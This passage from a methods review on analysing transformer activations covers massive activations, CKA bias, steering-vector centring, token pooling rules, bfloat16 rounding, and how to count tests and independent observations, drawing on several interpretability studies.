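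Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked the entropy, the attention sinks and the length of the BOS token's vector through the layers of six models as they processed about 7,500 maths problems. All three changed in the same layers. They then stopped the first MLP of LLaMA3 8B from adding anything to the BOS token. The entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. This intervention changes the model as well as the measurement, so it is strong evidence about the cause of the entropy valley but doesn't show how compressed the other tokens are in the ordinary model. Token exclusion is a better way to measure that. When Delisle and Tan dropped the first position, PC1 held only 3.9% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer, so the remaining tokens showed little sign of compression.

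The paper also suggests that compression helps with tasks such as classification, because linear probes on several question-answering and sentiment datasets worked best in the middle layers. Compression and the best probe results do coincide, but the argument is weak. If one token causes most of the low entropy, the entropy is a poor guide to whether the other tokens' vectors have become simpler or easier to classify.

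### Consequences for CKA and steering vectors

CKA is vulnerable to massive tokens in the same way, even though it centres its data. Suppose an analyst compares two layers token by token, PC1 holds a share $w$ of the variance in both, and each token has the same relative position on PC1 in both. Even if everything else in the two layers is completely unrelated,

$$\mathrm{CKA} \;\geq\; \frac{w^2}{w^2+(1-w)^2}$$

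When PC1's share is 97%, as in GPT-2, CKA is at least 0.999. Two middle layers of one model come close to meeting these conditions, because the residual stream carries the massive activations forward almost unchanged. Two different models could also meet them if both have massive activations only on the first token. A CKA near 1 between such layers may therefore reflect little more than where the massive activations occur. Leaving out the first position removes this guarantee in GPT-2, where PC1's share drops to 4%, but not in Qwen-2.5-7B.

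Centring changes a steering vector built by averaging the target texts alone, because that average includes the mean over all texts. It has no effect on a difference of means, where any common mean cancels. Suppose the mean over all texts is (10, 0) and sport texts average (10, 1). The raw sport average points almost entirely along the first axis, while centring gives (0, 1), the direction that distinguishes sport. In real models, the common mean can be close to the dominant direction, PC1. Delisle and Tan report a cosine of 0.95 between the two in Pythia-1.4B. Adding an uncentred average to the activations could therefore push the model mainly along PC1.

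Centring doesn't stop text length from affecting a difference of means. Suppose the first token of every text has a value of 3,000 along PC1, and the sport texts are 50 tokens long while the others are 60. Averaged over all tokens, the first token adds 60 to the sport mean and 50 to the other, so the steering vector gains a component of 10 along PC1 that reflects only text length. Dropping the first token from the averages removes this component.

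### What the model does with the dominant direction

It would be wrong to conclude that PC1 is just noise. Delisle and Tan edited the PC1 value in the middle layer while the model ran and measured the loss, where lower is better:

| Model | No edit | PC1 set to its overall average | PC1 set to its average at that token position | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
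| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |

The models depend on PC1. In GPT-2 and Llama, however, PC1's average value at each token position works as well as its real value, so PC1 can't give later layers much information about the particular text. In Qwen the position average isn't enough, presumably because massive activations occur at different positions in different texts.

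Owen and colleagues found the same pattern when they edited the massive activations directly. Setting them to zero raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 5.13 to almost 9,000, while setting them to typical values left it at 5.13. Zeroing had much less effect on some other models, raising perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B and from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models zeroing would severely affect.

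Timkey and van Schijndel had reported that removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity scarcely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. Their clearest results come from the final layer, after which no attention heads remain to use a sink, so they don't contradict the large effects in the middle layers. Shi and colleagues weakened the massive activations' influence on attention in Qwen3-4B without removing it, and scores on five benchmarks rose by less than one percentage point each. These gains are too small to show that the sinks are harmful, but they fit the view that the model needs the sinks and can work with weaker ones.

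An analyst can leave PC1 in the model and still exclude it from the statistical test, as the bypass does. Whether this loses information depends on the property under study. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four text-classification tasks, including sentiment and news topics. Removing PC1 changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model, and PC1 alone reached only 38–40%, compared with about 35% for guessing. Removing PC1 lost more information about a token's position in the text. In Gemma-2-9B, a regression on the full activations explained 97% of the variance in log position, but only 68% without PC1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the explained variance in how surprising the next token is fell from 55% to 19%.

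## Pooling comparisons: last token, mean, maximum or learned weights

After choosing axes, scaling and a set of tokens, an analyst still has to pool each text's vectors. In most current language models, attention is causal, so each vector can draw only on the text up to its own token, and the vectors are not equally informative. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", no vector before the last word can reflect that the sentence is false. In an encoder such as BERT, every token attends to the whole text, so every vector can draw on all of it.

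### What each rule keeps

Last-token pooling keeps the only vector that can depend on the whole text. However, the model uses that vector to predict the next token, so the vector may leave out information that doesn't help with the prediction, such as the topic of a sentence that has just ended.

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, including early tokens whose vectors depend on very little text. It can still win, because averaging cancels noise. Suppose a text has $T$ tokens, and two classes of texts differ by $\delta$ in their scores on $m$ of them. If every token also has independent noise with variance 1, a single informative token has an effect size of $\delta$. The average over the text has an effect size of

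$$\frac{m\delta/T}{1/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{m\delta}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The mean therefore beats a single informative token when more than $\sqrt{T}$ tokens carry the signal, or more than 10 in a text of 100 tokens. This threshold assumes independent noise, but noise in neighbouring tokens is usually correlated. If the noise of any two tokens correlates at 0.5, at least 72 of the 100 tokens must carry the signal for the mean to do better.

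Maximum pooling works well when a signal is strong but rare. Suppose one token out of 100, somewhere in the middle, scores 6 higher in one class, again with independent noise. The mean has an effect size of 0.6. The largest of 100 noise values averages about 2.5, so the maximum is about 2.5 in one class and 6 in the other, which gives an effect size of about 4.5. The last token carries none of this signal unless attention has copied it there.

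The maximum also grows with text length. The largest of 10 independent standard normal noise values averages about 1.5, and the largest of 100 averages about 2.5. If one class has longer texts, maximum pooling can separate the classes by length alone.

Learned weights can reproduce some of these rules or settle between them. A common version, the attention probe, learns a vector $\mathbf{q}$ that scores each token and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

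$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{x}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{x}_s}}, \qquad \text{score} = \mathbf{w}^\top\sum_t\alpha_t\mathbf{x}_t + b$$

With $\mathbf{q}=0$ this is the mean. A long $\mathbf{q}$ puts nearly all the weight on the token whose vector has the largest component along $\mathbf{q}$. An attention probe has about twice as many parameters as a linear probe, so it overfits more easily when there are few texts.

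The analyst can also pick the token by its role. In a long reply to a factual question, the answer may come early, followed by an explanation. Reading the vector at the answer's last token then makes more sense than reading it at the end of the reply, but this requires locating the answer first.

### Pooling vectors and pooling scores

The analyst can pool the token vectors and score the result, or score every token and pool the scores. The order makes no difference for the mean with a fixed linear probe, but it can change the result for the maximum.

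The order of pooling and encoding also matters for an SAE, because the encoder is nonlinear. Suppose an SAE direction's activation is its input minus 1, or zero if the input is below 1. On three tokens with inputs 3, 0 and 0, its activations are 2, 0 and 0, which average 0.67. If we average the inputs first, we get 1, and the activation is zero. Pooling before encoding therefore tends to erase directions that are active on only a few tokens. A comparison between SAE directions and a plain linear probe is fair only if both use the same pooling, since otherwise the pooling could account for the difference.

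Embedding association tests add another complication, because cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length but an average does. Suppose the reference vectors are (1, 0) for sport and (0, 1) for politics. A sentence has three token vectors, (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 5), and its association score is its cosine with sport minus its cosine with politics.

| How the sentence gets its score | Score | Association |
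|---|---|---|
| Average the vectors, then compute the cosines | −0.56 | politics |
| Compute each token's score, then average | +0.33 | sport |
| Last token only | −1.00 | politics |

The vectors for two of the three tokens point towards sport, but the third is five times as long and dominates the average. A sentence's bias score therefore depends on both the model and the extraction rule, so two studies can report opposite biases for the same model and sentences without either making a mistake.

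### Averaging the tokens a model generates

The most favourable evidence for the mean comes from text the model writes itself. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 captions of Wikipedia images. They generated 128 tokens per caption and recorded the final layer. They also ran the images through DINOv2, an image network which had no access to the captions. If the language model's vectors capture what the scenes look like, captions of similar images should have similar vectors.

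They measured this agreement with a version of CKA that corrects for the upward bias in small samples. As a check, they also computed the share of ten nearest neighbours that each caption and its image have in common.

| Rule, over 128 generated tokens | Corrected CKA | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.411 | 15.4% |
| Maximum | 0.351 | 12.4% |
| Weights derived from attention | 0.293 | 9.8% |
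| Best single token position | 0.291 | 9.1% |

The mean clearly beat the best single position, even though the researchers gave that position an unfair advantage by choosing it with the same score they report. Agreement rose as the mean included more tokens. Agreement varied very little across five runs that generated different text (a standard deviation of about 0.005). The mean also beat single tokens in other language models with up to 512 generated tokens. Weights derived from attention did hardly better than the best single token, but this is weak evidence about attention probes, whose weights come from training on the task.

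The average over prompt tokens reached a CKA of 0.184, against 0.410 for generated tokens, and single tokens near the end of the prompt did about as well as that average. Causal attention could explain this. The prompt opens with the instruction to imagine a scene, and the vectors of those words can't depend on the caption that comes after them, so including them in the average dilutes the information about the caption.

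Whether averaging the prompt is useless depends on the measure, however. Wang and colleagues also tested how well each vector retrieves, ranks and clusters captions whose images are similar:

| Vector | Nearest neighbour in common | Median rank of the first caption with a similar image | Agreement of clusters (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens, mean | 5.2% | 7 | 0.095 |
| Prompt tokens, mean | 2.7% | 12 | 0.040 |
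| Prompt, last token | 2.2% | 19 | 0.045 |
| Generated text, last token | 0.8% | 39 | 0.006 |

Here, averaging the prompt tokens works better than using the last prompt token for retrieval and ranking, and slightly worse for clustering. The last generated token does worst on every measure, probably because generation stopped after 128 tokens whether or not the text was finished. The last token can't summarise a text that is cut off partway, and one of the printed samples breaks off after the word "Now".

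Pooling explains only part of the gap between 0.410 and 0.184. The generated text also contains information that the caption doesn't. For a caption about the closed Poolbeg generating station, Qwen's output described it as a power station in Dublin. Both figures also come from the final layer, which suits generated tokens, whereas prompt tokens matched the images best in intermediate layers. Comparing each type of token at its best layer would presumably narrow the gap. An analyst studying how a model represents a given sentence can't simply switch to generated tokens, because that would measure the model's reply instead.

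Averaging more tokens doesn't always help either. When Qwen processed text written by another model, OLMo3-7B, agreement with the images rose and then fell as the average included more of the text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later text conflicted with what Qwen had learned in training. Their explanation fits the fact that OLMo's own vectors for the same text kept improving, but they illustrate it with only one caption, in which OLMo wrongly placed the Poolbeg station in Canada.

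### Does averaging itself raise the score?

An average is smoother than any of the vectors that go into it, and a similarity measure might give smoother vectors higher scores whether or not their content matches. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the averaged vectors 100 times and, separately, by shuffling the pairs so that each caption was matched with the wrong image.

When the pairs were correct, the noisy vectors agreed with the images less than the clean average did. Shuffling the pairs reduced agreement to the level of unrelated data, and removing the noise then made no difference. Ordinary CKA failed this test because adding noise raised it even when the pairs were wrong. A study that compares pooling rules with uncorrected CKA could therefore rank them by this artefact.

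So averaging doesn't create agreement where none exists. Wang and colleagues also conclude that different tokens carry complementary information, but their control can't establish this. Suppose every token carries the same signal, with variance 1, plus its own noise, with variance 9. One token then correlates with the signal at 0.32, and the average of 128 tokens correlates at 0.97. Shuffling the pairs would reduce both correlations to zero. The control therefore gives the same result whether the tokens carry complementary information or noisy copies of the same signal.

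Their other experiments don't fully separate the two explanations. They divided each generated text into thirds, averaged each third, and found that mixtures of the three averages beat the best single one. The same held for maths problems, science questions and descriptions of proteins, where the reference vectors came from model solutions or protein structures. Mixing three independent replies to the same prompt also helped, which is what noise cancellation would produce. Mixing descriptions of three different parts of one image helped too, and their content clearly differs, so both effects probably contribute.

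Averaging over layers instead of tokens did no better than the best single layer, which is further evidence that averaging does not always help. The errors in neighbouring layers may be too similar to cancel, since each layer changes the residual stream only a little.

Two more experiments help show what the average contains. When the researchers shuffled the words of the generated text and ran the model on the result, agreement fell but stayed above chance, so some of it comes from which words occur rather than how they combine. In the other experiment, they turned off the model's thinking mode and put the phrase "Let me recall what I know" before its answer. Agreement at single tokens jumped during the phrase, although the phrase has nothing to do with any image. The spikes tended to occur where the vectors were longer than usual. Single-token readings can therefore change a lot from one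 word to the next, so using a fixed position in generated text is risky.

### Rankings that disagree

Three other studies compared pooling rules on text the model only reads. Sadeghi and Becker compared them for truthfulness and sentiment in an appendix to their work on probing and steering. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, trained probes for environmental, social and governance content on expert-labelled sentences from company reports and news articles. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes to separate rhetorical questions from real ones in Twitter and Reddit posts.

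The table gives the range over the models named in each row. AUROC is the ranking measure from Sadeghi and Becker's probing tests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The metrics differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Models | Metric | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of an answer | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B | AUROC | 0.957–0.969 | 0.941–0.956 | 0.865–0.906 |
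| Sentiment of a review | same three | AUROC | 0.968–0.983 | 0.983–0.991 | 0.890–0.940 |
| Environmental content | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and 14B | accuracy | 0.943–0.951 | 0.940–0.944 | 0.945–0.950 |
| Social content | same three | accuracy | 0.903–0.905 | 0.911–0.917 | 0.920–0.922 |
| Rhetorical questions, Twitter | Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | AUROC | about 0.85–0.9 | no better | not tested |
| Rhetorical questions, Reddit | same two | AUROC | about 0.8–0.85 | no better, unstable | not tested |
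| Scenes in generated text | Qwen3 14B | corrected CKA | 0.291 or less | 0.411 | 0.351 |

Each of the three rules performs best in at least one row and worst in another. The maximum was worse than the last token in all six combinations Sadeghi and Becker tested, but it was the best rule for social content.

Some of the disagreement is too small to need explaining. Hazenoot and colleagues report that the last token is best for environmental content and the maximum for social and governance content. Their top environmental score, 0.951, came from the last token in Qwen 3 8B, but maximum pooling scored higher in two of the four models they tested, and the 95% intervals extend about one percentage point either way. Their best governance score, 0.864, came from maximum pooling in Llama 3.1 8B, where the last token reached 0.860.

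The result for social content is firmer, since the maximum came first in all four models and beat the last token by 0.7 to 1.9 points. However, all four models read the same 2,000 sentences, so the four results aren't independent. When the researchers trained on 1,000 sentences and tested on another 500, the last token did better in the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, by 0.904 to 0.890.

### Whether the direction was fitted again

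A more important difference is how the studies used the maximum. Hazenoot and colleagues took the largest value of each coordinate over the tokens and trained a new probe on the resulting vectors. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a direction to last-token vectors, scored every token with it without refitting, and kept the largest score. They took this rule from AxBench, a benchmark for methods of detecting and steering concepts.

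A direction that works at the last token can fail elsewhere because other tokens have their own typical scores along it. Suppose true answers score 1 and false answers −1 at the last token, but the word "the" scores 3 wherever it occurs. The maximum is then 3 for every answer that contains "the", true or false. This would account for the large losses under maximum pooling, of up to 0.10 for truthfulness and 0.08 for sentiment.

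For the mean, Sadeghi and Becker refitted the direction on averaged vectors, and the differences from the last token shrank to between −0.016 and +0.015. The two columns in their comparison therefore differ in both the pooling rule and the refitting. They also tried maximum scoring with a direction fitted to averaged vectors, and it never beat the last token. They did not fit a direction to vectors from every token position, which would have been the fairest test of scoring every token, and they say their result doesn't rule out that such a direction would work.

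Maximum pooling did well in studies that trained the probe on the pooled vectors and badly in studies that did not. This difference in training probably explains why the results conflict, but the tasks also differed. Running both versions on the same sentences would show whether the explanation is correct.

### Where in the text the answer becomes clear

For truthfulness, the refitted mean was still worse than the last token in all three models, clearly so in Llama and Gemma. For sentiment, it was slightly better in all three, but none of the gains was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both rules use the same kind of vectors from the same models, so the difference between the truthfulness and sentiment results must come from the texts.

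The condition that more than $\sqrt{T}$ tokens carry the signal fits this pattern. Sadeghi and Becker pooled only the tokens of the answer, which is often true or false because of its last few words, so the vectors before those words can't reflect whether it is true. A review expresses its sentiment throughout, and the probe used the first 120 words, so in a longer review the last token could fall in the middle of a sentence. It is a little surprising that the last token did as well as it did there, apparently because the model carries the sentiment forward from word to word.

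The results for rhetorical questions are more complicated. Yao and colleagues kept the first 64 principal components of each representation and fitted three linear directions at every layer, one from the difference of means and two from trained classifiers. With the difference of means, the averaged and last-token vectors did equally well in the early layers, with an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers the last token did better, reaching about 0.8. In an early layer, information has had little chance to move to the end of the text, so an average can include cues that the last token doesn't have yet. With the trained classifiers, the average never did better than the last token.

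The instability in the Reddit texts has several possible causes. Yao and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the signal in longer texts. But the Reddit paragraphs average 58.5 tokens and the Twitter texts 38.9, so length alone should make little difference, since by the simple formula the signal would have to cover about eight tokens instead of seven. The Reddit set is also much smaller, with 384 training examples against 3,200. A small sample can make any probe erratic, although the last-token probes trained on the same examples were steadier. If the averages included the first token, its massive activations would also make them depend on text length, which may well vary more among the Reddit paragraphs.

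The datasets also differ in where the question appears. In the Twitter data it comes at the end, after the tweet it replies to. In the Reddit data it can come anywhere in the paragraph, and the text that follows often shows that it is rhetorical. For example, one writer tells fan fiction authors that they don't want to invent their own characters, asks "Why not?", and immediately answers, but the vectors within the question can't reflect that answer, which comes after them.

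This would explain a result in the paper's appendix, where the researchers averaged only the question's tokens. On Twitter, this average was often as good as the last token and sometimes slightly better in the middle layers. On Reddit, it was less stable and often worse. The explanation isn't complete, because averaging the last 5 or 10 tokens gave the same mixed results, even though on Reddit those tokens usually come after the question. Still, under causal attention, the best place to read a property of a phrase may be well after the phrase.

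### The words around the text

Which token is last also depends on the prompt. Hazenoot and colleagues placed every sentence inside a question, for example one about whether the text discusses governance that ended with "Answer (yes/no):". The last token then belongs to the question and comes just before the model replies, so its vector is likely to contain something close to the model's answer. The mean also includes vectors from the question tokens after the sentence, which can draw on the whole sentence.

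The researchers compared seven wordings on the governance task, from the bare sentence to questions with a full definition. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst wording.

| Model | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 points | 1.6 points |

Across prompt wordings, accuracy in Gemma ranged from 0.830 to 0.878 with the last token and from 0.854 to 0.870 with the mean, so the last token gave both the highest and the lowest accuracy. These ranges are larger than most of the differences between pooling rules in the same study. Anyone who ranks pooling rules with one prompt may largely be measuring how well that prompt suits the last token. The mean seems the safer choice when there is no time to try several prompts.

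### Presence and amount

All these comparisons test whether a text has a property. The ranking changes when an analyst wants to know how much of the text has it. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs in which zero to ten sentences had a given label, and scored them with probes trained on single sentences. They compared mean pooling with whichever rule had been most accurate on validation data, using the rank correlation between the score and the number of sentences with the label.

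Across the four models and three topics, the mean-pooled probes reached correlations between 0.82 and 0.93. Probes using whichever pooling rule had been most accurate for single sentences reached 0.61 to 0.89. That rule was the mean in one of the twelve combinations, and the mean did better in ten of the other eleven, often by a wide margin. For governance in Qwen 3 8B, where the maximum had been most accurate for single sentences, the correlation was 0.82 with the mean and 0.61 with the maximum.

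Suppose each labelled sentence contains one token that scores 5 and all other tokens score 0. The maximum is 5 whether a paragraph has one labelled sentence or ten, while the mean rises in proportion to the number of labelled sentences. The last token has no fixed relation to that number, because it depends on what the model has kept from the earlier sentences.

The paragraphs were artificial strings of unrelated sentences, and the number of labelled sentences only roughly measures how strongly a text deals with a topic. Even so, the differences are much larger than those in accuracy.

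### Rounding

Averaging can also introduce large rounding errors. Many models store their activations in bfloat16, a number format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. If a program adds up a thousand ones and keeps the running total in this format, the total stops at 256, because 257 rounds back down. The average is then 0.256 instead of 1.

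Massive activations worsen the rounding error when a mean is computed from a running sum in bfloat16. Between 2,048 and 4,096, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 16, so a first token's value of 3,000 is stored as 3,008. Adding 5 for the next token gives 3,013, which rounds back to 3,008. If the remaining tokens have values of the same size, they are lost in the same way, and the mean on that coordinate reflects only the first token.

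Software often avoids this by keeping the total in a more precise format, but the finished average can still lose information if the program converts it back. If a coordinate averages 300.0 in one class of texts and 300.4 in the other, both averages round to 300 and the difference disappears. The last token and the maximum are less affected because they only select numbers that the model has already stored. A mean-pooled probe that performs at chance while a last-token probe works well may therefore reflect a numerical error rather than a property of the model. Converting the activations to 32-bit numbers before averaging, and keeping the result in that format, removes the problem and takes almost no extra computing resources.

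## Null models and replication: what counts as an independent observation

An analyst's choice of axes determines how many tests they run, and how they pool tokens determines how many observations go into each test. Every p-value depends on both numbers, and either can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### How many tests

A residual stream with 4,096 coordinates and 32 layers gives 131,072 columns to test. If none is related to the label, about 6,550 will have p < 0.05. The Bonferroni procedure divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The stricter threshold also misses weaker effects. With 50 texts per class, it raises the effect size needed for significance from 0.4 to about 1.1.

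The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates some false positives and limits their expected share among the results the analyst reports. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{kq}{m}$$

and reports the $k$ smallest, where $q$ is the tolerated share. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, four of them pass. Bonferroni has a threshold of 0.01 and keeps one. With $q = 0.05$, the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three pass.

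However, many of the 131,072 columns are correlated, so they provide fewer than 131,072 independent chances of a false positive. Each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so coordinate 300 is almost the same variable in layer 15 as in layer 16. If 4,096 coordinates were copies of one variable, they would amount to a single test, and Bonferroni would be far too strict. Correlation also makes false positives come in clusters. Among 4,096 coordinates with no real association, the average number of false positives is still 205, but one dataset may have hardly any and the next a thousand.

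Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so 50 components count as roughly 50 tests. An effect size of about 0.7 is enough to pass a Bonferroni correction, compared with 0.9 for 4,096 neurons. The lower threshold helps only if the signal lies on one of those 50 components.

An analyst can avoid estimating the effective number of tests by shuffling the labels, rerunning every test and recording the largest $|t|$. After many shuffles, the 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold. Shuffling leaves the correlations between columns intact, so the threshold accounts for them.

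The number of findings also depends on the null hypothesis. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used weights instead of activations to measure how closely the directions that one GPT-2 attention head writes to match the directions that a later head reads. Against the null hypothesis that the two heads are oriented at random, 47% of pairs matched significantly better than chance. Wang then tested a stricter null hypothesis, that a pair matches as well as typical pairs of the same kind at the same distance in layers. Only 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections (3.7%) passed this test, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at $q = 0.05$. Heads in untrained models matched no better than chance under the first null hypothesis, so the 47% reflects training, but it is useless for picking out particular circuits.

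### Choosing a unit and measuring it on the same texts

Suppose an analyst scans 4,096 independent neurons, picks the one with the largest $|t|$, and reports its effect size from the same texts. With 50 texts per class and no real associations, that neuron will typically have an effect size of nearly 0.8, but its expected effect size on new texts is zero.

Correcting for multiple tests guards against false positives, but the reported effect size can still be too large, because a real effect is more likely to rank first when noise has increased it. Choosing the best layer, pooling rule or number of components can inflate the effect in the same way. Making these choices on one set of texts and measuring the effect on another avoids the problem. An analyst who only needs a p-value can instead repeat the whole selection process in every shuffle.

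### How many observations

Tokens from one text share a topic, an author and a style, so their activations are correlated. If a text has $m$ tokens, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them correlate at $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. With 100 tokens per text and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. A sample of 100 such texts has 10,000 tokens but gives only as much information about the average as about 480 independent ones. Doubling the number of texts would double the information, but longer texts would hardly help, because 100 texts with this correlation can never give more information than 100/0.2 = 500 independent tokens.

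An analyst who treats the 10,000 tokens as independent gets $t$ values that are too large by a factor of √20.8, or about 4.6. A coordinate unrelated to the label then passes the 5% threshold two times out of three. Even with a Bonferroni correction, about 35,000 of 131,072 unrelated coordinates would pass.

The design effect also varies from unit to unit. A neuron that responds to commas might have a within-text correlation of 0.01 and a design effect of 2, while a component that follows the topic might have a correlation of 0.6 and a design effect of 60. Token-level tests therefore exaggerate the evidence most for units whose activation stays steady through a text, whatever the reason.

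This formula applies to labels that belong to whole texts. Other labels, such as noun or verb, change from token to token. For these, comparing tokens within a text removes the differences between texts and can make the test more precise, but the association within texts may have the opposite sign from the one across texts.

Some studies have very few independent texts. Enkhbayar's comparison of Melville with GPT-4 uses only one story per author, so splitting the stories into more chunks cannot show whether a neuron responds to Melville's style or to something else about his story.

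### Shuffling labels by token or by text

Permutation tests have the same problem if the analyst shuffles the wrong unit. Suppose two texts are about sport and two aren't, each has 100 tokens, and a neuron has its own steady level in each text for reasons unrelated to sport. There are six ways to choose which two texts get the sport label, so the sport texts have the two highest levels one time in six by chance. Shuffling the labels of whole texts gives this probability. If the analyst shuffles the 400 token labels instead, each group becomes a mixture of all four texts and the groups barely differ, so the observed difference looks far too large to be chance.

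The same thing happens in the sample of 100 texts. If the tokens have variance 1 and half the texts are about sport, the difference between the two class means has a standard deviation of 0.02 when the analyst shuffles labels across tokens and 0.091 when they shuffle labels across texts. A difference of 0.09 has a p-value of about 0.000007 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. Only the second p-value is right, because all the tokens in a text share the same label.

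Cross-validation needs the same care, because a probe can score well by recognising a text if tokens from that text are in both the training and test sets.

### One generated list as one observation

In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) had to decide what to count when a model generates its own text. They asked five chat models to name as many animals as they could. People given this task name several related animals, such as farm animals, then switch to another category, such as sea animals. The researchers wanted to know whether a model's activations differ before a switch.

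Leckie and colleagues generated 100 lists per model, each from a different random seed. Gemma-2-9B named 36 animals per list on average, so its 100 lists contain about 3,600 animals. They counted each list as one observation because the animals in a list depend on the ones before them.

In four of the models, they used the Jacobian lens, which converts a residual stream vector into a score for each word that roughly measures how likely the model is to produce it. The null hypothesis was that an animal's score just before the model names it is the same on average whether or not the animal starts a new category. They calculated the difference for each list and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across layers. From layer 8 onwards, the score was lower in all four models when the animal started a new category. In two of the models, it was significantly higher at an early layer.

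Leckie and colleagues also counted how many of the 25 highest-scoring words were animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. Models switched categories more often as this count fell. That could be because the category was running out of animals, so the null hypothesis was that the count predicts switching no better than the number of animals left in the category. They report that the count did better in every model except Qwen2.5-7B, but they divide the layers into five depth ranges and compare the models at whichever range had the strongest effect. In the full results, the count did better in four of the five ranges in Gemma-2-9B, but only in the last range in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

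The steering experiment's null hypothesis was that pushing activations along a "switching" direction changes the switch rate no more than an equally strong push in a random direction. The test pools the switch decisions from all the lists and treats each one as independent, which breaks the rule of one observation per list and makes the p-values too small. In Gemma-2-9B, steering raised the switch rate from 0.29 to 0.70, and 100 lists should be enough to establish an effect of that size under any reasonable analysis, but the weaker effects in other models are less certain.

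Even the tests with the correct count of lists support conclusions about only one prompt. Extra seeds give a more precise estimate of how a model responds to that prompt, but they don't show whether it would behave the same way with another. For a claim about language models in general, the study has five observations, from three model families.

### Shuffled labels and word statistics

Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, applied a permutation test to probes. The dataset has 636 short sentences, each with a score from −5 (despair or self-blame) to 5 (compassion or peace). Zhao trained ridge probes on five sets of transformer vectors, with one vector per sentence. The null hypothesis was that the scores are independent of the vectors. Zhao shuffled the scores $N = 200$ times, retrained the probe each time, and calculated

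$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels}}{N+1}$$

The real probes explained 63% to 79% of the variance in held-out scores, and no shuffle came close. The p-value was therefore 1/201, or 0.00498, for all five sets, the smallest value that 200 shuffles can give. Testing 4,096 neurons separately with a Bonferroni correction would require a smaller p-value, and therefore at least 81,919 shuffles. Recording the largest result from each shuffle avoids the need for so many.

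One of the five sets came from layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, which Zhao had chosen because it showed the annotated structure best. The test did not repeat that choice inside each shuffle, so the figure of 78% for layer 24 may be slightly too high. This makes little difference to the overall result, because the other four sets involved no such choice and most scored about as well.

Rejecting this null hypothesis shows only that the vectors contain something related to the scores, which could be the words themselves. Zhao therefore trained the same probe on word and word-pair frequencies, which explained 44% of the variance, and concluded that word statistics could not account for the result. That baseline is rather weak because it learns from about 500 sentences and treats "hopeless" and "despairing" as unrelated unless the training sentences connect both with low scores.

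*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used static word vectors, such as GloVe and Word2Vec, as a stronger baseline. These vectors are learned from which words appear near each other in a large collection of text, so related words have similar ones. The paper tested whether activations allow better decoding than static vectors do. One case was Gurnee and Tegmark's well-known finding that linear probes can read a place's location and a historical figure's year of death from Llama-2's activations.

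For multi-word names, Barenholtz averaged the word vectors. A second baseline used vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles, so places or people with the same name have different vectors. The table gives results on held-out names that have an article vector.

| Representation | Variance explained, latitude / longitude | Median error | Variance explained, year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
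| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km | 54% | 175 years |
| Static article vectors | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km | 80% | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 77% / 81% | 1,192 km | 74% | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 89% / 90% | 758 km | 82% | 84 years |

At least 96% of the variance in coordinates lies between countries, so thousands of places provide little more independent information than their countries do. Barenholtz therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole countries and whole centuries. On year of death, the difference between Llama-2 and the article vectors was 0.01, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.05, but on coordinates Llama-2 was clearly better.

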